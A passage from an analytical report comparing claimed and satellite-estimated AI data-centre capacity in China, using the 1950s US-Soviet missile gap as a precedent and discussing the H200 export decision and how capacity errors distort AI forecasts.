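Epoch AI used two signs of activity at Horinger that are visible without an infrared camera. Satellites record different colours of light a moment apart, so a spinning fan blade appears in a slightly different place in each colour. Coloured smears in the image therefore show that a fan is spinning. Running cooling towers also give off moist air, which condenses into visible vapour in cold weather.

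Building 1 showed the smears in June 2025, when Epoch AI marked it as operational with 42 MW. An image from 5 March 2026 showed vapour over some of Building 1's towers but none over Building 4's. A crane also still stood over Building 4, so Epoch AI didn't count it. By 12 May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked in front. Building 5 followed by 18 August, which brought the site to 170 MW. Building 2 had been structurally complete since June, but Epoch AI still doesn't count it. A local government announced in September that Building 2 had passed its completion filing, and Epoch AI allows three more months for installing servers.

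This test is stricter than the one that misled Epoch AI at Abilene, but it still shows only whether a building is on, not how full it is. Only some of the fans showed smears, and Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the surrounding district. If Huawei fills a larger share of its racks than its neighbours do, the estimate is too low.

On 6 November, Epoch AI calculated that Horinger had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. It had 18% of the American site's IT power at the time. A megawatt at Horinger supports about 480 H100 equivalents, compared with 1,240 at Abilene, because Huawei's chips do less computation with the same electricity. A Chinese site of Ascend 910Cs therefore needs about 2.6 times the power of a Blackwell site to match its computing capacity, so comparing the two in gigawatts overstates the Chinese site's relative capacity.

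Chip counts flatter it as well. Building 6, still under construction, can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use the Ascend 950DT:

100,000 chips × 76% occupancy × 0.5 H100e per chip ≈ 38,000 H100e

About 15,000 Blackwells would supply as much. Epoch AI doesn't expect the building to operate until February 2028.

### Ulanqab

Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, is the subject of the largest claims. The city has cool weather and cheap wind power, and Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume* cites a CNN report that companies plan almost 90 data centres there.

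Envision, a Chinese wind-turbine maker, opened its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab on 6 August 2026. In its press release, Envision (2026) described a facility "designed to" deliver one million petaFLOPS and support up to one million AI accelerators "at full build-out", on a campus that could grow to over 2 GW. The next day, Envision told reporters that the facility supports a million GPUs in parallel, without the conditions in the press release, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), which called it the world's largest single AI computing facility.

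The first phase of Envision's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia is 120 MW and has been allocated to two Chinese technology companies, according to Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026). SemiAnalysis researchers who visited in September also found 120 MW built and reported a plan for 800 MW of IT power by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. Epoch AI's change log lists the campus as starting operation on 1 November with 118 MW and 48,000 H100 equivalents. An Al Jazeera satellite investigation gives a similar date, with the first phase reaching customers in late October, but puts its power near 200 MW, according to Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*. Adding cooling and electrical losses to the 118 MW would explain only part of the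 difference.

800 MW can't power a million accelerators. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply about 1.5 kW of IT power per Ascend 910C and 1.8 kW per 950DT, so 800 MW would run 440,000 to 530,000 chips. A million would need 1.5 to 1.8 GW, which is consistent with the 2 GW campus but more than any capacity due before 2028. Envision's two headline numbers imply one petaFLOPS per chip, but it didn't state the precision. The Ascend 950 reaches that speed at 8-bit precision, so the finished facility would probably have about 500,000 H100e, ten times its current capacity.

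Ulanqab has a larger site than Galaxy. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 221 MW and 123,000 H100e at a campus that ByteDance may be using, more than at Horinger. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027. VNET, the data-centre company that owns it, describes it as part of a 10 GW building programme.

DeepSeek also wants about 1 GW in the city. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs and that filling the order could take Huawei more than a year. Those chips would provide about 81,000 H100e, the same as Horinger has today, and would draw less than 300 MW. Using the full gigawatt would take about 560,000 of them, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 this year for all its customers.

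### Z.ai and Meituan

Z.ai, a Chinese developer on a US trade blacklist, has finished a 1 GW data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it, according to *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* in Tom's Hardware. The report comes from Bloomberg, which cited one person familiar with the matter, and doesn't name the chip supplier.

The word "part" matters because, at Horinger's power per chip, 1 GW of IT power would run about 660,000 Ascends, four-fifths of the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues counted for all of Huawei's customers in 2025. One start-up is very unlikely to have got that many. Bloomberg's source also said that Z.ai has built or operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Five clusters of 20,000, for example, would need about 150 MW. Z.ai may well have a building and an electricity supply for 1 GW, but it almost certainly doesn't have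 enough chips to use that much power.

It is easier to believe that Z.ai uses Chinese chips at all. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that Z.ai was the only notable developer that had documented training a model on Huawei's Ascend chips.

Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, made the claim that outsiders have examined most closely. In June 2026 it announced that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether that was possible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, but it uses only about 48 billion for each token, or piece of text. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and Meituan disclosed 35 trillion tokens:

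6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Meituan also disclosed that its chips had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and suggests the 910B or a similar chip with 64 gigabytes. Cunningham estimates 1.7 million chip-days of work, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. This assumes that such chips run the model's own calculations at 30% of their peak speed, the rate Huawei reported for a tuned run of its own.

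Meituan's claim of a 50,000-chip cluster is feasible, and Cunningham judges it internally consistent. But the arithmetic doesn't establish the cluster's size, because 25,000 chips could have done the same work in a little over two months, and Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took. Even if the number is exact, 50,000 chips of the 910B's class amount to only about 20,000 H100 equivalents.

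| Project | Claim or plan | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Envision Galaxy | Up to 1 million accelerators, over 2 GW | 118 MW, 48,000 H100e |
| VNET | 10 GW programme | 221 MW, 123,000 H100e at Ulanqab |
| DeepSeek | About 1 GW, at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | Anonymous sources and a job advertisement |
| Z.ai | 1 GW built, part of it running | One anonymous source |
| Meituan | Training run on over 50,000 chips | Feasible by Cunningham's estimate, duration unknown |

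The first four plans total about 14 GW. All the Ascend chips that Huawei is likely to make in 2025 and 2026 would draw about 3.5 to 4 GW. Chips from other Chinese designers and from abroad add to that, but the plans compete for the same supply and can't all be filled soon.

### Idle chips, then a shortage

The usual complaint about Chinese data centres in 2025 was that many stood idle. From 2022 the government encouraged construction in remote provinces with plentiful energy, but nearby demand was weak and much of the hardware was underused. Tom's Hardware's *$37 billion 'Stargate of China' project takes shape*, which relayed a Financial Times report, said local governments were reluctant to give up the hardware. Beijing planned to link these sites and sell their surplus computing capacity. In December 2025, Mint's *China's AI power play* still described underused data centres and worries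 about overcapacity.

Some of that capacity was only planned. Bloomberg found plans for 39 data centres, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, with more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that American rules barred from sale to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Local officials could approve the buildings but not supply the chips. Those chips would have equalled about a sixth of all the smuggled capacity that Epoch AI estimates had reached China by the end of 2025.

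At the end of 2025, the national platform for sharing capacity could schedule work on 110 exaFLOPS, or 7% of the national total. By March 2026, CGTN reported that 1,370 exaFLOPS, or 73% of the total, was connected to it. Connecting a site may only mean that the platform can monitor it, so the increase doesn't show that idle chips came into use.

By late 2026 China's largest technology companies were instead complaining of a shortage of computing capacity. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that it would slow the training of the company's Hunyuan models, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortfall could get worse over the next two years. Both men had a reason to stress the shortage, since investors might otherwise blame the companies for falling behind, but other evidence supports them. China's statistics bureau put average daily use at several hundred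 trillion tokens in July, and the American restrictions of November cut off much of the capacity that Chinese developers rented abroad.

A shortage at Tencent doesn't prove that the remote sites have filled up, because a few hundred older chips in Qinghai can't replace a large training cluster. Some new facilities may also be waiting for chips. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Reuters sources who say regulators have told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. Racks probably sat empty in 2025 for lack of customers and now more often sit empty for lack of chips, though no public figure separates the two causes.

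### Capacity that outsiders may miss

Analysts could also be underestimating China's capacity. The Epoch AI estimates cited in this report for four Chinese sites (Horinger, Wuhu, VNET's campus and Galaxy) add up to about 305,000 H100e, a seventh of the ministry's total. The ministry counts 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each. Chinese authorities publish some useful documents, such as the completion filing for Horinger, but analysts have nothing as systematic as the American air permits.

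Companies under sanctions have reason to keep quiet about their suppliers, especially if their chips were smuggled. Hugging Face found no information about the hardware used for at least 40% of the leading models it examined, though that share includes American models.

China has withheld information about its machines before. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced supercomputers and probably had more of the world's fastest than the list showed. In November 2025, China's best listed system was below 0.1 exaFLOPS. A year later a Chinese machine, LineShine, was first in the world, according to Heffernan. LineShine may have been new, but the earlier list was still a very poor measure of what China could build.

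Undiscovered data centres affect estimates of who holds China's computing capacity more than estimates of the national total, because an estimate based on chip production and imports already includes the chips inside them. Smuggled chips are the exception, and the difference between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of them is more than half the total that the ministry reports for the entire country.

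## What has followed when capacity claims were believed?

Governments acted on estimates of a rival's hidden capacity long before anyone counted AI chips. In the late 1950s, the CIA and US military intelligence forecast how many nuclear-capable intercontinental ballistic missiles the Soviet Union would have ready to fire. Their forecast for mid-1961 was about forty times too high. Politicians and journalists called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap.

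### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, within weeks. In 1959 the US defence secretary, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In February 1960 the American agencies approved a forecast of Soviet launchers. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, compares that forecast with the numbers analysts later established. The table also includes a revised estimate from September 1961.

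| Date | Most agencies, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Revised estimate, September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (for September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

Air Force generals publicly cited the threat to attack President Eisenhower's defence policy. Several senators supported them, including John F. Kennedy, who became president in January 1961. McElroy's successor told Congress that there was no gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Soon afterwards, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, explained the forecast to a Senate hearing, and the senators pressed him on why the agencies had changed how they measured the threat.

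The error lasted partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged it. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted this boast as fact.

Analysts also had a sensible reason to expect many missiles. The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, so U.S. agencies assumed it would be widely deployed. The agencies based the low end of their forecast on the output of one factory and the high end on that of two. But the SS-6 was enormous, and its fuel couldn't stay in the tanks for long. Nobody in Washington knew that Soviet leaders had probably decided around 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile.

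There were signs that the Soviet missile programme was small. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 test launches between November 1958 and July 1959, but the Soviets had made only 15 by late August. CIA analysts calculated from American experience that the forecast build-up would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no trace of them. However, U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the launch sites could have been elsewhere. The flights ended when the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

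The agencies' estimates tended to follow their interests, with the Air Force giving the highest figures and the Army and Navy the lowest. The Air Force also kept a long list of suspected launch sites to itself until an interagency committee formally requested it. Analysts then checked about 95 locations and could confirm only one, the test range. The August 1960 estimate gave three forecasts for mid-1963, of 200, 400 and 700 missiles, and had 36 dissenting footnotes. British analysts had very similar evidence and came closer on ICBMs, though they did worse on shorter-range missiles. The American error therefore came from assumptions as well as missing photographs.

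### What ended the error

New evidence soon followed. In August 1960 a satellite from the American Corona programme returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. In October a new type of Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad. The Soviet press did not report the disaster, but analysts pieced it together from unusual flights to the test range and from secret sources, and learned that the Soviets were working on a successor to the SS-6. In December another Corona satellite photographed an ICBM site. In May 1961 the CIA circulated a report from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence spying for the Americans and the British, who called the missile gap a hoax.

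Even then the agencies changed their minds slowly. Their estimates ranged from "a few" to 125 launchers, according to a September 1961 memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Later that month they agreed on 10 to 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). By then they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and had identified three complexes under construction.

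They forecast the number for mid-1963 much as analysts now forecast data-centre capacity, by counting what was being built. They believed that each complex had eight launchers and took about two years to build. For the high figure, they started from 25 working launchers and assumed that eight complexes were under construction and four more would start by the end of the year:

25 + (8 + 4) × 8 = 121 launchers

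For the low figure they started from 10 and assumed six complexes, with two more to come:

10 + (6 + 2) × 8 = 74 launchers

The rounded estimate was 75–125, and the Soviets had 91. Counting construction sites worked far better than estimating what the factories could make. The Air Force still dissented and forecast about 250, partly because it considered Soviet foreign policy aggressive.

### Where the parallel with chips fails

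The missile gap is a poor precedent for the claim that Washington exaggerates China's computing capacity. The main American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were too high year after year, while the Commerce Department's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output was too low by a factor of four.

Huawei also doesn't boast as Khrushchev did. According to a June 2025 Reuters headline cited by the House Select Committee on China, the company's chief executive complained that the United States exaggerates Huawei's AI chip achievements. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) describes the company's "candid admission that supply cannot keep up" with demand.

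Corona's satellite photographs helped to settle the Soviet missile count because they could show launch pads. No photograph can show how many dies on a wafer work, so satellites won't settle Huawei's chip output. But Huawei has to sell its chips, which gives analysts evidence they never had about Soviet missiles. Market researchers count shipments, and the research firm TechInsights has examined the 910C and traced its critical components to Taiwan and South Korea.

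Small differences in missile counts also mattered because there was a threshold. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the highest of the three 1960 forecasts would have let the Soviets cripple most American bomber bases in an opening salvo by about mid-1961, and the middle one would have let them do so by late that year. No known number of AI chips suddenly gives a country a comparable ability.

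The policy conclusion also differed. In 1960, Americans who believed their rival was strong wanted more American missiles, whereas officials who believed Huawei was strong decided in December 2025 to sell better chips to China.

### The H200 decision

Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) gives the fullest account of why President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, but it relies on one person familiar with the deliberations. Officials considered options from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market to overwhelm Huawei. They decided to allow H200 sales and keep the latest chips for American customers, which they thought would preserve an 18-month lead.

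Two assessments of Huawei supported the choice. Officials concluded that its CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips. They also concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, which added urgency.

By this account, the production figure was a secondary reason. The officials also wanted Chinese developers to build on American technology, an argument for sales that would have held even if Huawei's output were small. But the figure still mattered more than that suggests, because it changes the estimated effect of the sales. If Huawei could make three million 910Cs, equivalent to about 2.4 million H100s, three million H200s would slightly more than double China's new supply. Chinese companies will more likely make the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2026, and the same sale would then nearly quadruple the supply.

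The estimate was much too high. If "a few million" meant two to three million, it was about five to seven times the 430,000 that Epoch AI expects. Officials could have found a better figure at the time, since Bloomberg had reported that Huawei planned about 600,000 910Cs for 2026, according to MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*. Like the old missile forecasts, the official figure may have described what factories could make if nothing else limited them.

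### The arguments over selling

Jensen Huang made the case for sales again on 1 December 2026, in prepared remarks to two House committees. He said the United States could not repeat the mistake it made with 5G, the mobile-network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier, and "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". According to IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*, he argued that restrictions give Huawei a protected home market, where it can develop products and set standards before expanding abroad. He accepted that national security must set the limits, and said Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers.

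McGuire had replied to this kind of argument within weeks of the H200 decision. He calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing capacity than it could make until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Current estimates support his calculation. Chinese output, at 1.1 million H100e in 2026, would pass three million a year in 2028 if it doubled annually, or in 2029 if it grew by 50% a year. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make one million chips in 2026 in his median case and two million in his high case. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is halfway between them.

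The figure of three million chips was McGuire's assumption, not a government plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the number of chips sold mattered more than the decision to sell them, because selling millions would risk "upending the AI race", while selling a limited number would have much less effect.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the claim that sales would create dependence. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes his view that China is determined to develop its own chips "one way or another", so sales would only give it a boost in the meantime. Amodei also has a stake in the question, because Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

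Their disagreement depends largely on whether H200s would replace Huawei's chips or add to China's supply. In 2026 they would mostly have added to the supply, because Huawei could sell more chips than it could make. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported that prices for Huawei's Ascend 950PR had risen by about 20%. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. Huawei's AI chip revenue was due to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, and DeepSeek had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and given Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to it.

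However, Beijing also helps decide whether Huawei has a protected market. Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had backed the sales, thought within days that China had seen through the strategy. Lutnick had said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth-best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. Senior Chinese officials found this insulting, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* (2026), and regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Chinese officials also considered making companies buy a set proportion of their chips from Nvidia's rivals, according to eNCA's *US allows Nvidia to send advanced AI chips to China with restrictions*.

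As a result, only about 20,000 H200s are known to have arrived. The mistaken estimate helped change American policy but barely changed China's computing capacity. McGuire's forecast of Beijing's behaviour was less accurate than his chip figures. He had thought China's refusal of the weaker H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, but China then restricted the better chips as well.

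### How an error in capacity becomes an error in time

AI forecasters often use computing capacity as an input, because developers with more of it can generally train more capable models. If capacity doubles at a steady rate, a forecaster can convert an error in capacity into an error in time:

Error in months = doubling time × log₂(claimed capacity ÷ actual capacity)

Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site's power has doubled about every ten months. A claim of twice the true figure therefore puts the trend seven months ahead if it is about computing, or ten if it is about power. In January 2026 Musk credited Colossus 2 with 1 GW when it had cooling for about 350 MW:

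10 × log₂(1,000 ÷ 350) ≈ 15 months

The claim about Colossus 2 itself was only three to five months early, measured by facility power. The 15-month error applies to anyone who took 1 GW as a measure of where the trend stood.

Forecasters who tracked computing capacity would have made a smaller error. The 550,000 Blackwell chips behind Musk's claim would have equaled about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, three times the actual record of 470,000 at New Carlisle, a ratio equivalent to about 11 months.

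Extrapolation makes the error much larger. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100e. Growth from there to 470,000 in January 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months, which leads to roughly 4 million at the start of 2028. Using 1.4 million for January 2026 instead implies a doubling about every four months and leads to 60 million. Serious forecasters use many sites, so one bad figure does less damage, but a series of premature claims would also make their trend too steep.

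Epoch AI also projects the record from companies' planned sites. In mid-2026, the largest site it projected for the start of 2028 was Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e, close to the 4 million projected from the trend. But Hyperion had no running capacity yet, so this projection depends on Meta keeping to its schedule.

Forecasts about China also depend on capacity estimates. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, tested Huang's statement that China was "very, very close" behind the United States. They used reported figures of 200,000 Ascends made in 2024 and a target of 400,000 for 2025. Later estimates were at least twice as high, at about 507,000 and 800,000. Their conclusion that China would remain at least one hardware generation behind still holds, as Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia. The underestimate matters little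 because Nvidia's expected output is 26 times Huawei's.

AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, came with a forecast of computing capacity that critics say left out Chinese production. The omission hardly matters for the world total, because the 1.1 million H100e that Chinese companies will probably make in 2026 is less than 5% of Nvidia's expected output. At a seven-month doubling time, that is about two weeks of growth.

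Leaving out domestic production matters far more for a forecast of how close China is. Smuggled chips may add about 550,000 H100e in 2026, so a forecaster who counted those but left out domestic production would miss two-thirds of the combined supply from both sources. China's official total more than doubled in the year to September 2026, which implies a doubling time of about nine months. At that rate, the forecast would place China more than a year behind its actual position.

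### Whether claims about a rival speed up a race

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes both the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations as struggling to make policy in response to a Soviet advantage that did not exist. The Soviet force then grew quickly, and a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian gave 205 to 235 launchers for mid-1964. In their September 1961 estimate, US intelligence analysts expected Soviet goals to depend partly on how many protected missile sites the United States built. If the false gap led Americans to build more protected sites, it may have helped cause the real Soviet build-up.

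But the same analysts believed that Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred launchers all along, and that work on the smaller missile began around 1958, before the worst of the American alarm. So the Soviets might have built just as many without that alarm. Sputnik and the Berlin crisis would also have given Americans reasons to want more missiles.

American politicians often describe AI development as a race. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that "losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But he was arguing for keeping advanced chips out of China, not for building American data centres faster. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to keep American AI from the Chinese military, and in the same speech called for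 limits on AI development. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, uses similar language to argue for selling chips to China. His prepared remarks stressed the importance of both winning the AI race and being in the Chinese market (KIOS, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Huang tells Congress he didn't compromise national security*).

Politicians who accept that China is close behind can support opposite policies. The claim seems to help them argue for policies they already favour, and there is little sign that it changes how fast companies build. American developers are already short of power and finished buildings, so fear of a rival can't speed them up much in the near term.

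Chinese chip makers appear to be expanding mainly because they are cut off from foreign technology, not because of American claims about capacity. They plan to raise monthly output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to World Journal, citing The Wall Street Journal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that insufficient production was the main constraint on Chinese AI chips for 2026 to 2028. Chinese companies would have a reason to expand even if every American estimate of their output had been right.
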